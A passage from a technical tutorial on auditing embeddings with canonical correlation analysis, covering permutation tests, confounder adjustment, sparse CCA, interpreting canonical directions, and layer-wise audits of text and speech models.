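One remedy is to keep only the embedding's leading principal components, the high-variance directions that SVCCA also keeps. With 50 components instead of 768 coordinates, the chance correlation between the embeddings of 1,000 documents and a random column drops from 0.88 to 0.22. Dropping the other components again loses any property stored in a low-variance direction.

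The right number of components depends on the data, so Helmer and colleagues advise against fixing a number such as 100 in advance. In the UK Biobank, they found that the correlation rose until they had kept about 10 behavioural components and 20 to 40 brain components, and then levelled off. Trying several numbers and reporting the best result is another search, so the tests described below must include that choice.

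The canonical ridge keeps every direction but penalises large weights. *Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis via Concave Minimization* (2019) notes that this requires choosing two penalties, one for each side. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) writes the penalised covariance as $(1-c)\Sigma+cI$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Setting $c=0$ on both sides gives ordinary CCA, while $c=1$ on both sides gives partial least squares, which maximises covariance instead of correlation and so favours high-variance directions.

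Helmer's group found that in small samples partial least squares gave similar weights from one sample to the next even when those weights were wrong, because the method pulled them towards the first principal component. A heavily penalised audit may look stable for the same reason, even if its weights are wrong. *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions* (2024) notes that its authors know of no theoretical guarantee for the accuracy of ridge estimates, and that these estimates usually give every coordinate some weight, which makes the directions hard to interpret. Sparse CCA instead sets most weights to zero.

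### Held-out correlations

An auditor can fit the weights on some of the inputs and compute the correlation between the two weighted sums on the rest. If the data are pure noise, this correlation will be near 0, because chance patterns in one sample don't carry over to another. Helmer and colleagues found that held-out correlations fall below the true value by about as much as in-sample correlations exceed it, so reporting both gives a rough idea of the true value.

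Holding out documents leaves fewer for training. With 1,000 documents, five-fold cross-validation trains on 800 at a time, barely more than the 768 coordinates, so the held-out correlation may be poor even if the property is present.

Tuning and testing need separate inputs, because a penalty chosen for its score on some inputs will look too good on those inputs. *Canonical Correlation Analysis in high dimensions with structured regularization* (2020) describes a nested cross-validation that divides the data into 11 parts, sets one aside for testing and chooses the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation on the other ten. This is repeated until each part has been the test set. In the paper's application, the average test correlation was 0.105, which is small but not inflated by tuning.

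### Permutation tests

Classical significance tests for canonical correlations assume normally distributed data and, according to *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications*, are sensitive to outliers. Most analysts instead rerun the analysis repeatedly, shuffling the rows of one dataset each time so that they no longer match the rows of the other. The p-value is the share of all runs, including the original, that give a correlation at least as large as the original one.

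In the example with 1,000 documents and one column, about 95% of shuffled correlations will fall between 0.86 and 0.90. An observed correlation of 0.88 is therefore no evidence of a relation. A correlation of 0.95 would be strong evidence, although the standard correction for the number of coordinates lowers the estimate of the true correlation to about 0.76. A permutation test can detect a relation but doesn't measure its strength. When the embedding has $n-1$ or more dimensions, every shuffle gives a correlation of 1, so the test can't detect anything.

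The shuffled runs must repeat every step that used the pairing between the two datasets. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* re-examined a study that had selected the brain measurements most correlated with symptoms, then tested the canonical correlations without accounting for that selection. The re-examination repeated the selection within each of 1,999 shuffles. An auditor who drops embedding coordinates that correlate weakly with the table must also repeat that step in every shuffle.

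Correlations after the first need a different test, as Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) explain in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*. Shuffling whole rows simulates data in which the two sides are completely unrelated. But to test the second correlation, the auditor needs to know what chance would produce after accounting for the first pair. Simple shuffling leaves the first pair's variation in the data, where it can contribute to the shuffled correlations for the second.

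Their solution tests one pair at a time:

1. Run CCA once and replace the original columns on each side with the canonical variates. On the wider side, add the directions that no variate covers, so that no variation is lost.
2. To test pair $k$, delete the first $k-1$ variates from both sides, shuffle the remaining rows of one side and rerun the analysis.
3. Raise each p-value to the largest one found so far, and stop at the first pair that is not significant.

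In simulations with 100 rows and no true relation, the simple procedure without a correction for multiple tests declared at least one of the 16 correlations significant in 18.3% of datasets, against the intended 5%. The stepwise procedure did so in 4.7%. Leaving out the uncovered directions in step 1 raised the rate to 91%. Audits are especially vulnerable to this error because embeddings usually have many more coordinates than tables have columns. When an embedding has 768 coordinates and the table has 26 columns, 742 directions have no counterpart.

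### When the relation is real but has another cause

A match can pass all these tests and still mislead. For example, chest X-rays might come from two hospitals, one of which has older patients and a different scanner. An encoder that represents only the scanner's image texture will then produce embeddings that correlate with age. The correlation will be stronger than in shuffled data, and it will also appear in held-out patients from the same two hospitals.

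This problem also occurs in text and satellite data. Longer documents contain more distinct words, so many columns of a word table rise together with document length, and the first canonical direction may mostly track length. In satellite data, nearby places resemble each other in almost every respect, so any two quantities that vary smoothly across space can correlate over a limited region.

If the auditor has recorded the confounder, partial CCA can remove its linear effect. With the confounders as the columns of $Z$, including a column of ones, it replaces each side by what a regression on $Z$ leaves unexplained:

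$$\tilde X = X-Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top X,\qquad \tilde Y = Y-Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top Y,$$

and then runs ordinary CCA on $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Suppose one embedding coordinate correlates 0.5 with age, while scanner type correlates 0.8 with the coordinate and 0.6 with age. The correlation that remains after adjustment is

$$\frac{0.5-0.8\times0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.6^2)}}\approx0.04.$$

Almost all of the apparent relation with age ran through the scanner.

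Adjusting for confounders complicates the permutation test because the residuals occupy fewer dimensions than the original rows. Shuffling them breaks this constraint, so the shuffled correlations come out too small. When Winkler and colleagues simulated 100 rows with 15 confounders and no true relation, the usual shortcut of shuffling the residuals gave false positives in 84% of datasets. Transforming the residuals to a smaller set of rows that can be shuffled freely brought the rate back to 5%. Larger samples shrink the error, but in a similar simulation with 1,000 rows, the shortcut still gave false positives in 7.7% of datasets.

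Partial CCA removes only the linear effects of recorded confounders. For example, regressing out latitude and longitude removes a linear trend across a map but leaves regional variation. The adjustment can also remove too much. Temperature depends heavily on latitude, so adjusting for latitude discards much of what the embedding encodes about temperature. The adjusted result shows whether the embedding encodes temperature beyond what latitude predicts, which may not be what the auditor wanted to know.

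### Splitting and shuffling by group

With group labels, an auditor can check for confounding without a linear model of the confounder. For example, shuffling patients only within each hospital preserves the differences between hospitals in every shuffled dataset. If the real correlation is no larger than the shuffled ones, hospital differences are enough to explain it. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* used this kind of restricted shuffling for related participants, with 10,000 reorderings that respected family structure.

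Another check is to hold out whole groups. Fitting a direction on data from some hospitals and testing it on others shows whether it works on scanners that were not in the training data. For satellite data, the groups are blocks of land, ideally with a gap between training and test blocks. A random split of pixels would put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

A direction can fail on new groups, such as new hospitals, either because the relation came entirely from the grouping or because the property is present but represented differently at each hospital. Shuffling within hospitals helps to separate these explanations, because a relation that holds in the same way inside each hospital will still be stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data.

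### Untrained networks and control tasks

Some properties are easy to recover from almost any transformation of the input. Even a network with random weights preserves information about a picture's brightness or a document's words. An auditor can therefore repeat the whole analysis on the same inputs with an untrained copy of the encoder. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the property is present in the representation, but the result isn't evidence that training made it recoverable.

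Control tasks test how much a probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Such a probe might memorise that "walk" is a verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

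Linear methods can memorise too. If a text uses 1,000 distinct words equally often, and each word has its own random number, a linear regression can predict much of the variation in those numbers from a 768-coordinate embedding that depends only on the word. Its expected $R^2$ on the data it was fitted to is 768/999, even with a million occurrences of those words. Splitting the data by word exposes this memorisation, but randomly splitting the occurrences doesn't, because the same words then appear in both the training and test sets.

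Critics have questioned how much a control score proves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language. In the task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model and found that it reached 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain what is needed to solve a random task. This control requires only word identity, which the representation contains.

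Controls built around a suspected confounder are more useful for an audit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states of a language model would work when patched. Success was known to depend on a state's position in the model's written reasoning. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by recovering position. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers examined outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

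Replacing "position" with "hospital" gives a direct test for the X-ray example. If each hospital is assigned a random number, the embedding's alignment with those numbers shows how easily it reveals where an image came from. Comparing alignment with the real ages to alignment with ages shuffled within each hospital shows whether the embedding contains information about age beyond what the hospital reveals.

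### An order for the checks

Cheap checks that can invalidate everything else come first.

1. Count the independent inputs and the dimensions on both sides. If the dimensions together exceed the inputs minus one, the first correlation is 1 whatever the data, and the auditor needs more inputs or fewer dimensions. With far fewer than 50 inputs per variable, a weak relation's directions are unlikely to be reliable.
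2. Run a permutation test on the entire procedure, using the stepwise version for later pairs. A failure means that the data provide no good evidence of a linear relation. In a small sample the property may still be there.
3. Compute the held-out correlation. If it is near zero after a successful permutation test, some relation probably exists, but the fitted directions are too inaccurate to use.
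4. Fit the analysis on two separate halves of the data and apply both sets of weights to the same new inputs. If the resulting variates disagree, the auditor can report a relation but shouldn't name its direction.
5. Adjust for recorded confounders and shuffle within groups. If the relation disappears, the confounder is enough to account for it, and the result does not support a claim about the named property on its own.
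6. Hold out whole groups. A failure here limits the claim to the sites, regions or vocabulary in the sample.
7. Repeat the analysis on an untrained encoder. An equal score means that the property is recoverable but that the audit has found nothing training added.

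## Working out what a canonical direction means

A canonical direction that passes these checks consists of two lists of weights, one for the embedding coordinates and one for the table's columns. The auditor still has to use these weights to name what the direction represents, such as "temperature" or "computer hardware". The table's weights are the natural place to start because its columns already have names.

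### Weights and loadings

The obvious way to read a direction is to look for its largest weights, but their signs can mislead. In the example with two coordinates and one column, $z_2$ has a weight of −0.78 although it correlates positively with $y$. Its loading has the right sign. For variables with variance 1, the loadings are

$$\Sigma_{XX}\,a=\frac{\Sigma_{XY}}{\rho}=\frac{1}{0.76}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.79\\0.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

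Statisticians call a variable like $z_2$ a suppressor because it helps a prediction mainly by cancelling irrelevant variation in another variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an extreme case. Let $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance. Then $x_1-x_2=s$, so the two weights are equal in magnitude even though $x_2$ contains no signal and has a loading of 0.

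A word table could produce the same pattern. "Drive" appears in posts about disks and in posts about cars, so a direction that tracks computer hardware might have a negative weight on "car" only because it offsets the uses of "drive" in posts about cars. An auditor who read only the weights might mistakenly name the direction "hardware versus cars".

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes the same remedy for linear models in general. Multiplying the weights by the inputs' covariance matrix gives each input's covariance with the output. In the paper's two-variable example, this assigns no importance to the suppressor.

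Weights and loadings can differ greatly in real data. In *Understanding the Relationship between Cotton Fiber Properties and Non-Cellulosic Cell Wall Polysaccharides*, two measures of fibre length have weights of −0.64 and 0.81 on the same direction, but loadings of 0.13 and 0.41. One polysaccharide measurement has a weight of −0.72 and a loading of 0.64.

Weights are also less stable than loadings. *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction* warns that small changes in the data can alter weights considerably, and recommends using loadings to judge which variables matter. *Dynamic multivariate patterns of brain structure–neuropsychiatric symptom associations in long COVID* also reports cross-loadings, the correlations between a variable and the other side's variate. In ordinary CCA, a cross-loading is the loading multiplied by the canonical correlation.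 For $z_2$ it is $0.26\times0.76\approx0.2$, which is also the correlation between $z_2$ and $y$.

Loadings can also mislead, because each one ignores the other variables. If an embedding tracked rainfall but not leaf area, leaf area would still have a high loading, because wetter places have more leaves. Its weight would be near zero if the table also included rainfall. An auditor therefore needs both the loading and the weight.

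The sign of a loading also depends on how the column is coded. The brain-behaviour paper reversed the signs of some columns, after which the top loadings all had the same sign. In an earlier analysis of such data, life satisfaction and a positive cannabis test had seemed opposed. Coding the test as "negative for cannabis" expresses the same relation with loadings of the same sign.

Anyone who wants to edit an embedding also has to choose between the weights used to read a property and the direction along which the property changes the embedding. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first a filter and the second a pattern. In the example, the filter is $(1.22,-0.78)$ and the pattern is $(0.6,0.2)$. If the auditor deletes the part of each embedding that lies along the filter, a new linear probe can still recover 14% of the variance in $y$. If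 the auditor instead deletes the part along the pattern, a linear probe can recover none of it.

### Directions with nearly equal correlations

Suppose the first two table variates are temperature $t$ and rainfall $r$, uncorrelated and scaled to variance 1, with canonical correlations of 0.61 and 0.59. Now rotate both sides by the same angle $\theta$, so that the first table variate becomes $t\cos\theta+r\sin\theta$. Variates from different pairs are uncorrelated, so the new correlation is

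$$\rho_1\cos^2\theta+\rho_2\sin^2\theta.$$

At 45 degrees the correlation is 0.60, a fall of only 0.01, but the direction now means "warm and wet" instead of "warm". With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of a correlation of 0.6 is about 0.02, even without the extra error that comes with many dimensions. A second sample could easily give "warm and wet" and "warm and dry" where the first gave temperature and rainfall.

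Both results describe the same plane. The auditor can report that the embedding encodes temperature and rainfall about equally well, but has no evidence that either one has its own canonical direction. The sum of a column's squared loadings over the tied variates does not change under rotation. For temperature, the loadings are 1 and 0 before the rotation and both about 0.71 in size after it, and the squares sum to 1 in both cases.

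Statistical guarantees for estimated directions often have the same limit. Wu and colleagues bound the error of their estimates only after rotating them to best match the true directions. In their simulations, they set all the true correlations equal and scored each method by the angle between the true and estimated subspaces. Their results therefore support claims about what several directions span together more than they support naming a single direction, unless that direction's correlation is well separated from those of its neighbours.

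### Sparse directions

Ordinary CCA gives nearly every variable a nonzero weight, and 1,000 word weights are too many to read at once. Sparse CCA sets most weights to exactly zero by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. A variable keeps a nonzero weight only if the weight improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

The running example shows what this does. The table gives the weights after rescaling the variate to variance 1:

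| Method | Weights on $z_1$, $z_2$ | Loadings of $z_1$, $z_2$ | Correlation with $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CCA | 1.61, −1.02 | 0.79, 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 1.37, −0.53 | 0.95, 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.60 |
| No penalty, treating $z_1$ and $z_2$ as uncorrelated | 0.78, 0.26 | 0.99, 0.88 | 0.52 |

A penalty of 0.2 removes $z_2$ and lowers the correlation from 0.76 to 0.60. The variate is now just $z_1$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $z_2$, so a variable with zero weight can still be related to the direction. The milder penalty keeps $z_2$ with a negative weight. As *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out, sparse weights can still highlight suppressors, because the best prediction may depend on them.

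The last row treats the variables on each side as uncorrelated with one another, which makes the computation much easier. The most popular version of sparse CCA, which Daniela Witten and colleagues published in 2009, uses this simplification. In the example, the resulting variate correlates less with $y$ than $z_1$ does alone.

The simplification can also produce duplicate directions. Wu's group applied the popular version to gene activity in 30 samples of mouse cells, where many genes rise and fall together. Variates that should have been uncorrelated had correlations above 0.90, so the second direction mostly repeated the first. Words in a document collection also occur together, so an auditor using this method could give two names to one pattern.

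The popular version sometimes does better than the new method that Wu and colleagues propose, at least on correlation. On brain tissue from 46 people in a study of alcohol-use disorder, one way of tuning it gave a held-out correlation of 0.48, against 0.40 for the new method, although the new method had the lower squared error. In *Statistical Embeddings for Similarity, Retrieval, and Interpretable Alignment of Numeric Tabular Datasets*, Kunz, Merickel and Wilson (2026) applied the popular version to embeddings of sentences that describe datasets. The algorithm can give different answers from different starting values, so they ran it from five random starts and kept the solution with the highest correlation. This helps with the instability, but the method still assumes that the variables are uncorrelated.

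### Estimating the product first

The new method is called ECCAR. It begins with a single matrix that combines all the directions and their correlations:

$$B=\sum_i\rho_i\,a_i b_i^\top.$$

Each entry of $B$ links one embedding coordinate with one table column. In the running example, $B$ consists of the regression weights, 1.22 and −0.78. ECCAR estimates $B$ in three steps.

1. **Fit $B$ with a penalty.** Minimise

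$$\frac12\left\lVert\frac1n XBY^\top-I_n\right\rVert_F^2+\lambda\sum_{j,k}|B_{jk}|,$$

where $I_n$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix $\frac1n XBY^\top$ has an entry for every combination of one document's embedding with another document's row in the table. The first term pushes these entries towards 1 for true pairs and 0 for mismatched ones. The second term sets most entries of $B$ to zero.

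2. **Split it.** Take the singular value decomposition of $B$ and keep the leading parts, one for each direction wanted.
3. **Rescale.** Adjust the directions so that the variates on each side have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.

Without the penalty, the solution is $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{YY}^{-1}$, which fully accounts for the correlations within each side. Adding the penalty avoids inverting the two large covariance matrices, which can't be inverted when there are more variables than inputs. The auditor can also choose the number of directions after the first step, which takes a lot of computation.

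ECCAR does not resolve tied directions. If two correlations are equal, $B$ is the same for every rotation of the two pairs, so the penalty is too. The method also tends to keep one variable from a highly correlated group and drop the rest, even when they are all relevant. If "disk" has a weight and "drive" has none, "drive" may still be relevant. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a second penalty that tends to keep correlated variables together, or penalising known groups as units.

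The assumption that only a few embedding coordinates matter is a more serious concern for audits. In the theory, the number of inputs required grows with the number of relevant coordinates multiplied by the number of relevant columns. With 750 coordinates and 1,000 words, a direction that used 20 of each would need about 3,000 documents, times an unspecified constant. A direction that used 300 coordinates and 20 words would need about 45,000, times the same constant.

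There is no general reason to expect such concentration in an embedding. The signal from the burn scar that Young and Keshav studied was spread over many of the 128 coordinates. Rotating an embedding also changes which weights are zero, so sparse CCA lacks the invariance that makes ordinary CCA convenient. Sparsity is easier to justify on the table side, where the auditor wants a short list of words.

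### The newsgroup audit

Wu and colleagues tested ECCAR on the 20 Newsgroups posts, whose topics they grouped into seven categories such as computing, religion and politics. They embedded each post with all-mpnet-base-v2, a public text encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, and they report an embedding length of 750. The table contained word-frequency scores for the highest-scoring words in the collection.

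They ran the analysis with four directions for a coarse view and ten for a finer one, choosing these numbers by where the singular values levelled off in repeated samples of 3,000 posts. The fit they show in detail uses 3,000 posts, 1,000 words and ten directions. At that size, ordinary CCA would give a first correlation of about 0.91 even for unrelated data, so they needed some form of penalty.

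ECCAR had about the same squared error on held-out posts as SAR, an older sparse method that alternates between fitting the weights on the two sides. SAR sometimes had a slightly lower error, but its results varied more, especially when there were few posts. ECCAR was between 100 and almost 1,000 times faster, which makes it practical to repeat the analysis on shuffled or resampled data.

In most of the directions, the words with the largest weights came from one or two categories. The first combined computing with religion and politics. The fourth was the hardware direction, with "windows" and "graphics" on one side and "disk" and "scsi" on the other. The fifth separated posts about guns or general policy from posts about Middle East politics.

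SAR found similar variates, apart from reversed signs, so the pattern does not depend on the details of ECCAR. But both methods used the same posts, so their agreement cannot show that a different sample would give the same fourth direction. The popular version of sparse CCA mixed the categories much more and gave no clear axes.

The paper calls the numbers behind these word lists loadings, but they are weights, so some of the listed words could be suppressors. Correlating all 1,000 words with each variate would show whether "graphics" and "disk" really fall on opposite sides, and would identify related words that the penalty dropped.

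### How much sparsity costs

*Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues, 2026) measures how an alignment changes as its weights become sparser. The researchers used three separately trained models of signals from wearable devices. Two take in a pulse signal from an optical sensor, and the third takes in movement. Each model turns a minute of data into a vector of 256 numbers, and the researchers averaged the vectors for each person. They fitted the alignment on 80% of a group of 30,000 people who were not in the training data, and evaluated it on the rest.

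Penalties of up to 0.02 kept more than 95% of the alignment that ordinary CCA found between a pulse model and the movement model. Penalties above 0.04 made the alignment substantially worse. This shows that a sparse alignment can be nearly as strong as a dense one. However, the analysis aligned two models with each other, so neither side had named columns, and it is unclear whether the same holds between an embedding and a table.

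The total can also hide losses for particular properties. Katuwal and colleagues trained classifiers on one model's aligned components and applied them to another's. They scored the results with a measure called AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages over all pairs of models show that the effect of the penalty depends on how the researchers re-expressed the embeddings beforehand:

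| Property | Starting components | No penalty | Penalty of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Independent components | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Sex | Principal components | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Age 18–39 | Independent components | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Age 18–39 | Principal components | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Independent components are directions chosen to be as statistically independent as possible. The choice of components determined whether a sparsity penalty helped or hurt, but it made little difference without a penalty, as the invariance of CCA would suggest. An auditor who reports a sparse direction should therefore specify the coordinates in which they applied the penalty.

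### From a word list to a name

In the newsgroup audit, the researchers named the directions after looking at the 25 words with the largest weights in each, coloured using a separate topic model. They also knew which newsgroups the posts came from. The names are plausible, since the collection has separate groups for hardware, Windows and graphics. But the contrast between "windows" and "graphics" on one side and "disk" and "scsi" on the other could also be one between display and storage.

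The two names lead to different predictions. A post about a faulty monitor concerns hardware and display, while a post about disk-compression software concerns software and storage. An auditor can collect new posts of both kinds and check which side of the direction their embeddings fall on. Posts that avoid all the listed words are also useful, because a direction that tracks a topic should still place them correctly.

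In a fair test, the auditor fixes the weights and the name in advance. People who haven't seen the word list then rate how well new posts fit the name, and the auditor correlates their ratings with the embedding-side variate. Wu and colleagues did a less formal version when they plotted posts within a category and saw the subtopics separate.

The test has to use the embedding-side variate because the name comes from the table, and a name can fit the word list very well but the embedding poorly. For example, suppose the canonical correlation is 0.6 and the ratings correlate 0.9 with the table-side variate. If the ratings were exactly a weighted sum of the table's columns, they would correlate $0.9\times0.6=0.54$ with the embedding-side variate. Otherwise, that correlation could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89.

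It also helps to include properties that should not match. Katuwal and colleagues compared their components with 23 attributes that they had not used to find them. Seven of these were blood types, which have no known direct effect on pulse or movement signals. One component was associated most strongly with sleep problems, while associations with blood type remained low throughout. If blood type had matched as strongly, the match with sleep problems would have been little evidence for labeling the component that way.

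None of these tests guarantees that the auditor has thought of the right property. Suppose the encoder tracks whether a post asks for help, and the table has no column for this. Suppose also that the frequencies of "disk" and "scsi" correlate 0.6 and 0.5 with asking for help and, to keep the arithmetic simple, not at all with each other. CCA would combine the two words into a variate with a canonical correlation of

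$$\sqrt{0.6^2+0.5^2}\approx0.78.$$

The result would pass a permutation test and hold up on new posts from the same collection, and the auditor would name it "hardware".

The mistake would show up in hardware posts that aren't requests for help, since their embeddings would fall on the wrong side. A good way to find such cases is to read the new posts where the name and the embedding disagree most. If they suggest another property, the auditor can record it for every post and adjust for it with partial CCA. In this example, the relation with the two words would then disappear.

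A sparse autoencoder might find a feature for asking for help even if nobody had thought to include a column for it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts sparse autoencoders with earlier methods that depend on axes chosen in advance. Someone would still have to work out what the feature tracks, as with the fire features in the satellite embeddings.

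## Tracking linguistic content through the layers of text and speech models

An auditor who can run an encoder can align the representation from each layer with the same table, keeping the inputs and columns fixed, and plot the score against depth. The same procedure works on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training.

A curve of scores across layers is easier to interpret than a single score. The main layers of a network usually have the same width, so chance inflates their scores by similar amounts. A rise from 0.4 at layer 2 to 0.6 at layer 7 is therefore informative even if it is unclear whether 0.6 is high. Comparing scores between models of different widths is riskier.

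### Scoring word vectors against linguistic tables

The first audits of this kind examined word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context and have no layers to compare. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) built two tables with a row for each word. The semantic table came from SemCor, a collection of texts annotated for word senses. The table's 41 columns give the share of a word's uses that fall under each broad sense, so "fish" has 0.68 for animal and 0.16 for food. The syntactic table came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar. It has 45 columns for parts of speech, and "light" has 0.52 for noun and 0.41 for adjective.

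QVEC-CCA is the first canonical correlation between word vectors and a table of linguistic features. The earlier QVEC matched coordinates to single columns of the table and summed the correlations. Its score changed when the vectors were rotated, and vectors with more dimensions scored higher. QVEC-CCA is unaffected by rotation and stays on a fixed scale, although vectors with more dimensions still tend to score higher by chance.

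To find out whether the score was useful, Tsvetkov and colleagues trained 21 sets of word vectors and used each set in several language tasks. They correlated the scores with task performance across the 21 sets. For comparison, they did the same with three older tests, which check whether words that people judge similar have similar vectors.

| Task | Table | Correlation with QVEC-CCA | Correlation with the older tests |
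|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics | Semantic | 0.77 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Metaphor detection | Semantic | 0.73 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Sentiment | Semantic | 0.93 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Syntactic | 0.23 | −0.38 to 0.20 |
| Sentence parsing | Syntactic | 0.50 | −0.21 to 0.68 |

The semantic table was a good guide to tasks that depend on meaning. The weak result for tagging is surprising because the syntactic table records exactly what the taggers had to predict. With only 21 sets of vectors, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with no relation. One possible reason for the weak correlation is that the taggers also used the rest of the sentence, which could make up for what the vectors lacked.

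### Following a language model through training

Saphra and Lopez studied when a language model acquires linguistic categories. Their model had an embedding layer and two recurrent layers, which process text one word at a time and retain information from earlier words. They trained it for 50 passes over 227 million words of Wikipedia and examined it after each pass.

Saphra and Lopez compared a language model with taggers, separate networks trained to predict the next word's tag, rather than with a table of tags. They computed the SVCCA score between each layer of the language model and the corresponding layer of a fully trained tagger. The tags were parts of speech, semantic categories, and topic, meaning which of 100 Wikipedia articles a word came from. A tagger can process any text, so the comparison needs no annotated test data. But a tagger's representation also contains a lot of information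 other than the tags. To measure how much similarity comes from this other information, they also trained taggers on shuffled tags, which still resembled the language model to some extent. Only similarity above that level is evidence that the language model represents the tags.

In the recurrent layers, similarity to the taggers was highest for part of speech. Similarity for topic was lowest, took longest to stabilise, and stayed below the level for shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech earlier than topic. In the embedding layer, similarity to the taggers declined during training, which they attribute to growing specialisation in predicting words.

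The comparison of part of speech with topic is fair, since both taggers were trained on the same articles. The comparison with semantic categories is weaker because the semantic taggers were trained on a different collection, while the part-of-speech tagger was trained on text that the language model had also been trained on. The ranking also changed when the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one. This part-of-speech tagger lost its consistent lead, and a tagger trained on a finer set of parts of speech ranked highest.

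Saphra and Lopez also trained ordinary probes on the language model after each pass. The probes' accuracy hardly changed even though the model was still improving, and they conclude that probes are ineffective for studying learning. But the two methods may have measured different things. Probes could have recovered a word's part of speech almost from the start, while the way the layer represented it continued to change.

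### From sound to meaning in speech models

Speech models suit a layer-by-layer audit because they start from a raw sound wave. The open-source model wav2vec 2.0 learns without transcripts, by picking out a hidden stretch of a recording from among distractors. Its first layers turn the sound into a sequence of vectors, one for each short frame. The next layers, 12 in the Base version and 24 in the Large version, use attention to combine each frame with information from the rest of the recording.

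Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, audited this model. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, extended the work to ten models, and Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, covers more models and compares methods. The thesis uses these tables:

| Span of sound | What the table records | Columns |
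|---|---|---|
| Frame | Energy in each frequency band | 80 |
| Phone (a single speech sound) | Which phone it is | 39 |
| Word | Which word it is | 500 |
| Word | Pronunciation, as a vector learned from sound | 128 |
| Word | Parts of speech, from the Penn Treebank | 45 |
| Word | Broad senses, from SemCor | 41 |

The last two tables come from Tsvetkov and colleagues. The recordings are audiobooks from LibriSpeech, a public collection, and alignment software located each phone and word. Pasad represented each word by the average of all its frame vectors. For a phone, she averaged only the middle third of its frames, because neighbouring sounds affect the edges.

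The score is projection-weighted CCA, a weighted average of the canonical correlations. Pasad fitted the directions on 80% of each sample, tuned the penalties on another 10% and computed the score on the remaining 10%. An average suits these tables better than the first correlation alone because, when the columns were phone or word labels, she found that the first correlation was high at every layer and that differences between layers appeared only when she included further pairs of directions.

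In the 12-layer version of wav2vec 2.0, the 2021 audit found a progression from sound to meaning. The first attention layers were most similar to the frequency bands. Information about phones peaked around layers 6 and 7, word identity followed a similar curve, and word meaning peaked at layers 7 and 8. The progression then reversed, with most of the later layers becoming more like the model's own input features again. Pasad and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The reversal fits the training objective, which requires the last layers to identify a hidden piece of the input.

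In the 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, phone information peaked twice, at layer 11 and around layers 18 and 19. Information about word identity was high from layer 12 to 18, and information about meaning peaked at layers 14 to 16. Where phone information dipped, the model may have replaced local detail with information from the wider context. A model of the same size trained on 960 hours had no such dip, which suggests that the amount of training data, not the number of layers, caused it.

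The layer where "meaning" peaks depends on the table used to measure it. In 2021, the table's columns came from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text, and similarity peaked at layer 15 of the Large wav2vec 2.0. With the SemCor senses, the thesis puts the peak at layer 11. The sample and the details of the score had also changed, so the table may not account for the whole shift. Still, an auditor should describe the layer 15 result as a peak in GloVe similarity rather than in meaning.

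The SemCor scores could also reflect memorised words, since every occurrence of a word has the same row in that table. With 4,000 words and 768 coordinates, memorisation alone could produce a correlation of about 0.44, unless the held-out data contained different words. One of Pasad's results counts against this explanation. In the Large versions of three models, the meaning score peaked at the layer where the word-identity score dipped slightly. If meaning scores came mainly from memorised words, the two scores should rise and fall together.

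### How the training target shapes the curve

Pasad found that an untrained network's representations changed little from layer to layer, so the shapes of the curves come from training. The shapes also varied with what each model had learned to predict.

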